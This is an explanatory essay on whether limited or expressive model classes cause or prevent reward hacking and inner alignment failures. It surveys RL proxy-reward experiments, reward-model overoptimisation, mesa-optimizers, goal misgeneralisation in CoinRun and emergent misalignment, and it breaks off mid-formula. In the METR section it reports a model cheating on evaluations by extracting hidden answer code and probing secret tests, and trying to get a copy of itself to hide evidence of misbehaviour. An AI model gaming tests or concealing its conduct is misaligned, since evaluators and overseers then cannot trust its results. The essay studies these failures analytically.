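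In the COVID-19 simulation, the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many signs of infection were visible, and so kept hospital use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public might not accept restrictions that early. In the insulin task, the proxy measured health risk, but the true reward measured the cost to a poorer patient. Larger networks lowered the risk by giving more insulin, which cost more than it saved in emergency visits. People could reasonably disagree with either of these true rewards, so the traffic result is the clearest case of harm.

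In Riverraid, by contrast, larger networks earned more of the true reward, the game's score, when trained on one proxy that rewarded surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. They scored more points because they steered better and survived longer, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start.

In most cases, the proxy reward had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even in the fully trained agents, so the proxies were not obviously bad. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network, which in one traffic task had only four hidden units. Each of their three detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score about 50%.

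These experiments measure capability rather than expressivity. In the traffic example, even a tiny network can represent a policy that always brakes, so the small networks probably behaved better because training did not lead them to stop their cars. Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable without adding parameters, by giving them more precise actions, better observations or longer training. The first two enlarge the set of possible policies, but longer training does not. In Riverraid, longer training on the second proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, eventually lowered the true reward. Larger networks trained on the same proxy showed no such drop.

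### Larger policies and larger reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied the sizes of both the policy and the reward model in RLHF. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model, trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on them, and then optimised policies against the proxies.

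The gold reward first rose and then fell. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward closely followed:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

This peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. Halving β doubles both the peak's height and its distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets. With both methods, larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could optimise against them for longer before the gold reward fell. A richer class of reward models therefore made the problem less severe.

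Extra size did not replace data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues found that larger policies did not exploit the proxy faster, contrary to their expectation. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same for both. The larger policy gained less from training because it started with better answers. One suggested explanation is that the extra parameters only helped it model the human demonstrations on which it was first trained.

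This is limited evidence against the idea that larger policies always exploit a reward more. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. The gold reward also came from another model, so the experiment couldn't detect cases where human judges approve of something they don't really want.

With DPO, one network has to represent both what people prefer and how to respond. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as answer length. If people often prefer longer answers, a small model may learn to write at length even when the extra text adds nothing. Here too, a richer model class seems to reduce reliance on a proxy.

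Experiments with more recent reward models also show gains from enlarging either the reward model or the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses language models as judges and rates the resulting policies by Elo, a score based on head-to-head comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answered without reasoning first, the average of the top five ratings rose from 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion. Doubling the policy to 8 billion parameters with the smallest judge raised the average from 1467 to 1645. Among judges that reasoned first, however, the average was lower with 14 billion parameters (1437) than with 8 billion (1488). These are averages of top ratings, so they don't show how far quality would fall if training continued past its best point.

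### Models that exploit their tests

By 2026, language models were cheating often enough to interfere with measurements of their ability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

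METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. It also hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to obtain information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software, and the estimate depends heavily on how it counts those attempts:

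| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. Transformer notes that, by the usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges in the model's documentation that Sol sometimes cheated.

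Expressivity can't explain the differences in the table, because all three estimates are for the same model weights and differ only in scoring. METR adds that its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats. Comparing models of different sizes would not isolate expressivity either, since they usually also differ in training and tools.

Sol's cheating does resemble Ofer's example, however. If a model copies the expected answer from hidden source code, its submission may be identical to an honest one, and a test that checks only the submission gives both full marks. To tell them apart, METR has to look at how the model produced its answer. Under METR's usual rule, the score therefore depends on more than the final answer, as in Ofer's exception, but METR can penalise only the cheating it detects.

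METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour too. It also praised OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought, because such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

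METR says it could become more worried if later models appear to cheat much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A training penalty for detected cheating gives the same score to a model that has stopped cheating and one that cheats without getting caught. METR thinks that ruling out undetected cheating would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't normally get before a model's release.

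## Can a limited model class cause or prevent an inner alignment failure?

A limited model class can cause or prevent an inner alignment failure. Such a failure requires a model that pursues an objective of its own, and the class determines whether its models can pursue objectives, and which ones. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call this internal objective the mesa-objective, and the objective that training optimises the base objective.

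A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if the two objectives agree in new situations as well as in training. It is pseudo-aligned if they agree only on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues describe three kinds of pseudo-alignment, and divide the first, proxy alignment, into two special cases:

| Kind | What the model pursues | Why it does well in training | What can go wrong later |
|---|---|---|---|
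| Proxy, as a side effect | Sweeping dusty floors as often as possible | Sweeping cleans the floor | It scatters the dust so that it can sweep again |
| Proxy, as a means | Getting dust into its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source of dust | It vacuums up the soil in a potted plant |
| Approximate | Nearly the base objective | The difference is small in training | The difference grows in new situations |
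| Suboptimality | Reducing the amount of stuff in existence | It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt | It learns the truth and stops cleaning |

Approximate alignment depends most directly on expressivity. Programmers can define the base objective outside the model, for example with a slow and detailed simulation, but the mesa-objective has to fit inside the network. If the network can't represent the base objective exactly, even the best mesa-optimizer in the class will pursue a slightly different objective.

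In suboptimality alignment, a model's limitation hides a bad objective rather than causing it. For example, a robot whose objective is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence may clean only because it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. A model class that allows a more accurate world model could therefore make the robot's behaviour worse without changing its objective.

### Goals that take too much computation

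A network may be able to represent the base objective and still end up with a simpler proxy, because the proxy leaves it more computation for planning. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who care about things like food, community and avoiding pain. If a child cared only about spreading its genes, it would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, reasoning that a dislike of pain makes unnecessary.

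Caring about genes would also have required an inborn model of DNA, because early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA exists. Food and pain are much easier to specify in terms of what people sense. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution only as an analogy, and warn that the analogy would not hold under close scrutiny.

The same trade-off could arise in a network. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the network can run 1,000 steps per decision and checking a plan takes 10. If it pursues the base objective, it first needs 800 steps to work out how its actions affect that objective, which leaves time to check 20 plans. If it pursues a proxy, it can check 100. When the plans' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 20 is worth about 0.952 on average and the best of 100 about 0.990. Even if choosing by the proxy loses 2% of that value, the result is 0.970, so training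 favours the proxy.

With 10,000 steps, the first network can check 920 plans and averages about 0.999. The second still loses 2% and averages 0.979, so training now favours the base objective. If the proxy caused no loss in training, extra computation would not make training favour the base objective.

Penalising a model's running time is therefore risky. Hubinger and colleagues expect the penalty to make mesa-optimizers less likely to arise, but to make those that do arise more likely to pursue a proxy.

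They also argue informally that gradient descent may find proxies first. A robot that pursues sweeping needs to model how its actions affect sweeping. A robot that sweeps in order to pursue cleanliness also needs to model how sweeping affects cleanliness, and this second model is useless without the first. Training might therefore produce a robot that is good at sweeping before one that pursues cleanliness.

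### A straight line on new inputs

Fitting a straight line to a curve shows how a limited class can do well in training and badly elsewhere. Suppose the target is x², the class contains only straight lines, and the loss is the average squared error. If the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, or (1/12)/(1/12) = 1. The average of x² is 1/3 and the average of x is 1/2, so the intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The same method gives the best lines for other ranges:

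| Training inputs | Best line | Average squared error from 0 to 1 | Average squared error from 1 to 2 | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x − 1/6 | 0.006 | 1.339 | 1.83 |
| 1 to 2 | 3x − 13/6 | 1.339 | 0.006 | 3.83 |
| 0 to 2 | 2x − 2/3 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 3.33 |

The correct value at x = 2 is 4. The first line's average squared error is 241 times higher from 1 to 2 than on its training range, 0 to 1. More data from that range won't help, because the line is already the best one there. A class that contains quadratics can recover x² from either range, since any three points on the curve determine it.

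Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) shows that ordinary unweighted fitting is best if the model class contains the target. If it doesn't, then with enough data it is best to weight each training example by how common its input is in deployment relative to training.

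For example, suppose the training inputs run from 0 to 2 but deployment uses only those from 1 to 2. Inputs below 1 get a weight of 0, and inputs above 1 get a weight of 2. The weighted fit is 3x − 13/6, the best line for deployment. But if all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, there are no examples from the deployment range to weight.

When the class does contain the target, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems, no method improves on ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Maximum likelihood achieves this without using any data from deployment. For a quadratic fitted to n noisy examples with inputs between 0 and 1, the average squared error is about 3σ²/n on that range and 255σ²/n from 1 to 2, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ² = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the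 error from 1 to 2 is only about 0.00026.

*Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) concludes that covariate shift is a serious problem when the model is misspecified. Covariate shift also causes difficulty when the model is correctly specified, since the quadratic needs 85 times as much data to be as accurate from 1 to 2 as from 0 to 1. More data can make up for this, but the straight line's error stays at 1.339 however much data it gets.

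Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) prove in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* that training can pick a model that does badly under covariate shift, even if another model in the class is nearly right everywhere. Suppose a class contains two models. The first is always off by 0.1, so its average squared error is 0.01. The second is exactly right on 96% of training inputs and off by 0.49 on the other 4%, so its average squared error is about 0.0096 and training picks it. If deployment then consists entirely of the rare inputs, the second model's squared error is 0.24, while the first model's would still be 0.01.

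Amortila and colleagues avoid this by comparing two models only on inputs where their predictions differ substantially. In the example, that leaves just the rare inputs, where the first model is clearly more accurate. Their method requires no information about deployment, but the model class must contain a model that is close to the target everywhere. No straight line is that close to x², because every line is off by at least 0.5 somewhere between 0 and 2.

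### The error that no training can remove

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound for classification that separates this problem from others. With unlimited data, every classifier h in the class H satisfies:

deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + D + λ

Two classifiers in H may disagree at different rates in training and in deployment. D is the largest such difference for any pair in H. The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single classifier in H achieves.

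In the exclusive-or example, suppose the switches are never both on in training and never both off in deployment, with the other three cases equally likely in each setting. The straight line for "at least one is on" makes no errors in training, and the one for "not both on" makes none in deployment. No line avoids errors in both, and the lowest total error rate across the two settings, λ, is 1/3. D is also 1/3, so the bound on the trained classifier's deployment error is 2/3. Its actual deployment error is 1/3, because it gets "both on" wrong.

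A network with a hidden layer can represent exclusive or, so its λ is zero and the bound falls to 1/3. But training may still produce "at least one is on", which fits the training data equally well, and the deployment error is then 1/3 again.

Better training can't reduce λ, because λ depends only on the class and the two settings. Ben-David and colleagues say that when λ is large, we cannot hope to find a good classifier for deployment from training data alone. One may still exist, as "not both on" does here, but nothing in the training data favours it. λ can also be large because the right answers change between training and deployment, in which case a larger class may not help.

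### What kind of failure is it?

The main definitions of alignment differ in how they classify the line x − 1/6 when it fails between 1 and 2. Under Hubinger's broad division from early 2020, architecture belongs to inner alignment. If the loss covers inputs from 0 to 2, x² is its minimiser among all functions, so the loss is outer aligned and the failure is inner. If the loss covers only inputs from 0 to 1, it is not outer aligned, because a function can match x² there and do anything above 1.

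The answer is different under Hubinger's later terms. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, only a mesa-optimizer can be inner aligned or misaligned, and a straight line isn't one because it doesn't perform a search. But the line isn't robust, meaning it doesn't perform well on the base objective outside the training distribution.

The definition relative to H concerns the line with the lowest loss. A line has no goals, so we judge it by whether its answers are acceptable. Suppose the loss covers inputs from 0 to 2 and we can accept errors of up to 0.5. The line 2x − 1/2 meets this standard, but squared error selects 2x − 2/3, which is off by 2/3 at both ends. This loss is misaligned relative to H, and engineers could fix it by minimising the largest error instead. If we can accept errors of only 0.4, no line is good enough, so engineers would need a new architecture rather than a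 new loss.

In the setting of *Low stakes alignment*, where engineers can retrain before mistakes add up, it matters whether retraining removes the failure. If the inputs move permanently to the range from 1 to 2, retraining gives 3x − 13/6 and the error falls back to 0.006. If the inputs keep coming from the whole range from 0 to 2, retraining gives 2x − 2/3 and reduces the error only to 0.089.

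Hubinger argued on AXRP that generalisation still matters when a model is retrained, because the model has to act on each new input before anyone can correct the result. If one action does irreversible harm, later feedback comes too late. The low-stakes assumption excludes such actions, so his argument is compatible with it.

### Incompetence or competent pursuit of a proxy

Hubinger also distinguishes capability robustness from objective robustness. An agent is capability robust if it still performs well in deployment on its behavioural objective, the goal it appears to pursue. It is objective robust if that apparent goal fits the base objective. On AXRP he described a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the end. In deployment, the mazes are larger and the arrow is somewhere in the middle. If the model gets lost, its capabilities have failed to generalise, but if it navigates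 skilfully to the arrow, its capabilities have generalised and its objective hasn't.

The straight line doesn't fit this division well. It is incompetent above 1 if its apparent goal is to predict x², but perfectly competent with the wrong objective if its apparent goal is to output x − 1/6. The second description is uninformative because, by that standard, anything is competent at being what it is. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about a bottle cap, whose apparent goal may be just to behave like a bottle cap.

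The distinction becomes useful when the line is part of a system that plans. Suppose a delivery robot searches for the speed x with the greatest benefit minus damage, where the benefit is 2x and the damage is x². The robot learns to predict damage from experience at speeds from 0 to 1, but the part of its network that makes this prediction can represent only straight lines, so it learns x − 1/6.

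The robot then maximises 2x − (x − 1/6), or x + 1/6, which means going as fast as it can. In training, its top speed is 1, which is also the best speed. After deployment, its top speed is 3, so it drives at 3, where the true value is 6 − 9 = −3, compared with 1 at speed 1. The robot searches and drives competently, but it pursues an approximation of the base objective that is no longer accurate.

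If the robot could represent quadratics, it would have learned x² from the same data and stayed at speed 1. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a similar design, which combines hard-coded search with a model trained directly to predict the base objective. The design removes some sources of pseudo-alignment, because training rewards accurate predictions rather than only good behaviour. It doesn't guarantee robust alignment, since the training data don't determine the predictions in new situations.

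In practice, we can tell the two failures apart by looking for a simple goal that the system keeps achieving while it fails at the intended one. The robot reliably reaches its top speed, so we can predict what it will do with a faster motor. A robot that swerved off the road at speed 3 would fail at every plausible goal, so we would call it incompetent. Limited expressivity can cause either failure, depending on whether it affects the part that evaluates plans or the part that finds and carries them out.

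### Classes too small for search

A sufficiently restricted model class contains no mesa-optimizers, so it rules out inner alignment failures in the original sense. Hubinger and colleagues called the variety of algorithms that training could find in a model class its *algorithmic range*, and later its *model capacity*. They expect mesa-optimizers to be more likely in architectures that allow a wide range of computations, such as networks with memory, which can save intermediate results and continue a search over many steps. A transformer that writes out its reasoning has a visible form of such memory. Limiting its opaque serial depth would restrict the search it could do without writing it out.

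As a commenter pointed out, the older term, "algorithmic range", is useful because it is distinct from expressivity. A tabular model, which stores a separate answer for every input, can represent any function if it has enough rows, so its expressivity is unlimited. But its algorithmic range is very narrow because it only looks up answers. Hubinger and colleagues say it can therefore never be a mesa-optimizer.

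Shrinking a model class can also backfire by excluding programs that don't search while keeping ones that do. Suppose a maze has one route out, with 10,000 turns and three choices at each. Storing the route takes about 2,000 bytes, while a program that searches any maze for a route might take only a few hundred. A class limited to programs of up to 1,000 bytes would then exclude the stored route but keep the search. Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on a model's size to favour compact solutions such as mesa-optimizers, and limits on running time to disfavour them.

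Even if a model class contains mesa-optimizers, training may not produce one. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can reach a model only by a path along which performance improves more or less steadily. Half a search algorithm may be useless, and training would then have to continue through a stretch of little or no improvement before the complete algorithm helped. A larger class may offer more paths, but Hubinger and colleagues leave open how easily real training methods could follow one.

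### What a smaller class costs

Restricting the model class lowers performance more on some tasks than on others. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search adds nothing. In chess and Go, the best programs that Hubinger and colleagues knew of in 2019 combined learned heuristics with hand-written search. Hand-written search reduces the benefit of learning to search, so it may keep performance high without mesa-optimizers.

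They offer a toy model of when learned search pays off. It measures optimisation in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies P bits and spends f(x) of them on producing a model that can supply x bits of its own in each situation. It divides the rest among N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. The total for each situation is:

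(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5 and the total is 1,002.5 bits, compared with 1,000 if the model does no search. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50 and the total is 125 bits, compared with 100. Excluding search loses 2.5 bits in the first case and 25 in the second. A difference of 25 bits is equivalent to picking the best of about 33 million policies instead of taking one at random.

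Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. One reader doubted that a good search algorithm would be about equally hard to learn in every environment, since real search relies on knowledge of the task. But the model explains why they suggest restricting the tasks each system is trained for. Many narrow AI services, each trained for a few kinds of situation, would benefit less from learned search than one general system, and together they might still be competitive with it.

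In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter claimed that heuristics alone, without search, could achieve arbitrarily good performance. Another replied with a game designed to make this impossible. The player starts with a random string and adds A or B on each of ten turns. After each turn, the game replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code with no known pattern. The player wins if the first bit of the final hash is 1.

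Guessing wins this game half the time. Trying both options on the last turn wins 75% of the time, searching the last two turns wins about 94%, and searching the last three wins over 99%. A network too small to compute the hash can do little better than guess. The first commenter agreed that the game was an exception but said the claim was meant for "realistic" tasks, and admitted to having no definition of those yet.

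A class without mesa-optimizers can still produce models that follow proxies. A model made up of heuristics might learn to turn towards green arrows without searching for anything, and Hubinger has said that his maze example doesn't require a model that obviously runs a search. The heuristic model would probably be less able than a mesa-optimizer to adapt its behaviour to reach the arrow in an unfamiliar maze, which would make it less dangerous but also less useful.

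Hubinger and colleagues call a large model capacity "both a blessing and a curse", because it makes approximate alignment less likely but mesa-optimizers more likely. The chance of getting a pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizer is the chance of getting a mesa-optimizer multiplied by the chance that such a mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned. Suppose, for illustration, that these two chances are 0% and 100% for a small model class, 50% and 90% for a medium one, and 90% and 40% for a large one. The products are 0%, 45% and 36%, so the medium class is the most dangerous, because it has room for search but often too little room for the right objective. If the large class's chance of pseudo-alignment were 60%, its product would be 54%, and it would be the most dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues give no such estimates, and they say it is unclear how capacity affects other forms of pseudo-alignment, including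 the kind where a model behaves well in training only to deceive its trainers.

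## Does a sufficiently expressive model class prevent inner alignment failure?

A larger model class may be able to represent the right objective where a smaller one could only approximate it. This gives some hope that good enough training would find a model that behaves as intended in every situation, because if the class contains such a model and the loss is right, no other model scores better.

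A sufficiently expressive model class doesn't by itself prevent inner alignment failure, because other models in the class may score equally well in training and behave differently afterwards, and enlarging the class adds more of them. For instance, if every door in a training maze is red, a model that goes to red things scores as well as one that goes to doors.

### When the class certainly contains the truth

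D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training set-up underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. In one of their examples, the model class contains the right model because they used a member of that class to generate the data.

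The example is a standard model of an epidemic with two adjustable numbers. β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 per day. Then β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both fit the data. In a population of a million, the number of people infected at once peaks at about 300,000 with the first pair of values and about 15,000 with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at the start of training.

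To look for the same problem in large networks, they trained each network many times and changed only the random seed, which determines details such as the initial weights. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, got 75.9% of ordinary test images right on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. Copies of a larger classifier trained on far more images averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but their scores still varied much more there than on ordinary images.

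They also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All the versions matched people's ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But the versions differed in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

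Differences between seeds help distinguish underspecification from what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong feature. For instance, a classifier of skin lesions may rely on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious ones. The ink reflects the doctors' judgement, so the best model for the training data uses it, and we expect every seed to produce a model with the same flaw.

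The spread among the 50 image classifiers shows that training didn't fully determine their behaviour on pixelated images, but it doesn't show that the model class contains a classifier that handles such images well.

### Can only imperfect search cause an inner failure?

Wentworth requires an objective to be right on every distribution of inputs. If it is, he thinks only imperfect search can cause an inner failure, which seems to save the hopeful argument. He treats the objective, the data and any prior as one unit because an objective has no definite meaning without the data. For example, swapping "true" and "false" in the formula that scores a classifier has the same result as swapping the labels in the dataset.

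With finite data, however, even a perfect search can return the wrong model, such as the maze agent that goes to red things. Wentworth could reply that the data were wrong, so this is an outer failure. His claim would then still be true, but it would depend on having the right data, which engineers can't ensure just by improving the search over models. A commenter similarly objected that choosing the objective, data and prior so precisely that only the intended model is optimal seems about as hard as specifying that model directly.

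Abram Demski thinks it is misleading to describe training as a search for the best-scoring model. Training can't score a model on situations that never arise in the data, so something besides the loss must determine what the model does in them. Demski points to early stopping, the common practice of ending training before the loss reaches its minimum. Engineers do this because a model with a slightly higher training loss is sometimes better on new data, so they aren't simply aiming for the lowest loss.

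Demski says the core of the inner alignment problem is that no formal result links the training objective to the objective a model learns. One researcher suggested roughly shaping a model's early objectives, for example by making it strongly prefer cooperation or avoid risk. Demski replied that without a formal link, nobody could be confident of even this rough control. A commenter pointed out that the learned objective must come from the loss, the data and the biases of the training method. Demski agreed, but said that in realistic training we have no strong reason to make any particular prediction about the result.

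Machine learning researchers try to show that the loss of large networks has few bad local minima and many good ones. A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves. The commenter also remarks that, while having many good minima is reassuring if the only aim is a low loss, it makes it more likely that some of them give a model that behaves well in training only in order to deceive its trainers.

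### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on this problem uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent got a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent often missed it and ran skilfully to the end of the level, as if its goal were to move right. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, and counts it separately from levels in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

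The model class could represent the right behaviour. When the experimenters placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels, the agents misgeneralised less often, and the rate fell further as the share of such levels rose. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to learn to handle coins anywhere. The reward correctly identified the goal throughout, but in the original levels it gave the same score for reaching the coin and for reaching the end.

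Success rates alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests the difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that runs right will presumably hit many coins on the way.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This improved the agents' results, but when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that its internal state didn't represent the coin at all. Training can therefore produce a network that ignores the coin even when the model class includes networks that keep track of it. The finding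 also makes it less clear that the agent had a wrong goal in the full sense. It may have learned to run right without searching for ways to get there, in which case it would not be a mesa-optimizer.

### Larger models and misleading features

When several features predict the right answer in training, a model's size can affect which of them it uses. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) made networks much larger than needed to fit every training example. This lowered the average error on new data but could raise the error on minority groups of examples, where a usually helpful feature points to the wrong answer. The effect depended on how small the minority was and how clear a signal the misleading feature gave.

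Their explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising fewer examples. Suppose 1,000 pictures show either water birds or land birds. The background matches the bird in all but 50 of them, and the bird is too blurred to recognise in 100. A model can classify by the background or by the bird, and memorise the pictures its rule gets wrong.

| Rule | Pictures to memorise out of all 1,000 | Pictures to memorise after cutting to 50 of each kind | Error without memorising, if both kinds count equally |
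|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the background | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Go by the bird | 100 | 10 | 10% |

A large network trained on all the pictures has less to memorise if it classifies them by the background. Giving the 50 unusual pictures more weight in the loss doesn't help, because the number to memorise stays the same. The same weighting helps a network that is too small to memorise anything, since it can reduce its error from 50% to 10% by classifying by the bird. Engineers can instead discard most of the ordinary pictures when training the large network, so that classifying by the bird leaves it less to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where discarding majority examples worked for large networks and giving the minority more weight failed.

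Larger models don't always rely more on misleading features. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) used ordinary training, in which the engineers don't know which group each example belongs to. Across several kinds of image and language networks, larger models never did worse on the worst-performing group and sometimes did better. Larger pre-trained models did consistently better on two standard tests. These findings are compatible with the earlier result, which concerned training with group labels.

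Sometimes a misleading feature improves a model's predictions even on new data from the same source as the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between test loss and reliance on such a feature. In those cases, more data from the same source would not remove the problem.

### Narrow training, broad misalignment

Recent evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on prompts from other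 subjects.

The loss in these experiments rewards bad advice, so it is not outer aligned. But the experiments still show how training selects between models that fit the same data. A model that gives bad medical advice but is harmless on every other subject could fit the medical examples as well as a broadly misaligned model.

Such a model exists, and training can find something close to it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on bad medical advice and tried several safeguards:

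| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Bad medical advice only | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| With a KL penalty | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| With 5% selected safe examples | 1.48% | 52.35% |

The KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the original as in RLHF, reduced both the bad medical advice and the broader misalignment. The safe examples removed most of the broader misalignment and left the medical behaviour intact. For these examples, Kaczér and colleagues picked harmless answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between the rows mean little.

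The penalty also discourages useful changes. When Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped, it scored at most 1% with the penalty and at least 30% without it.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why training produces the general solution when a narrow one exists. They found, according to Kaczér and colleagues, that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the model's weights than the narrow solution and is more stable. They could suppress it with a KL penalty, but it came back after very little further training without the penalty.

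A toy calculation shows how a preference for small changes can have broad effects. Let s be a number that makes advice worse on every subject, and m a number that affects only medical advice. The badness of medical advice is 3s + m, and the badness of all other advice is 3s. Both numbers start at zero, and training minimises the squared difference between 3s + m and 1. The solution s = 0 and m = 1 would make only medical advice bad. But s has three times as much effect on medical advice as m, so gradient descent changes it three times as fast and ends at s = 0.3 and m = 0.1. Medical advice then has a badness of 1, and other advice has a badness of 0.9.

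The toy model doesn't explain why the narrow solution didn't last in the real models once the penalty was removed. If training in the toy model started from s = 0 and m = 1, it would stay there, because the loss is already zero. The instability in the real models must therefore have some further cause.

The original model may already contain something like the number s. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that bad examples from four unrelated subjects have in common. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations of this kind for relying on complicated, subjectively defined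 manipulations of a model's internals.

### What selects among models that fit

Training data are the best understood influence on which model training returns. Suppose a rival disagrees with the intended model on a share p of the inputs in the training distribution. The chance that n random examples all miss the disagreement is (1 − p)^n. If the class contains K such rivals, the following number of examples is enough to expose all of them with probability at least 1 − δ:

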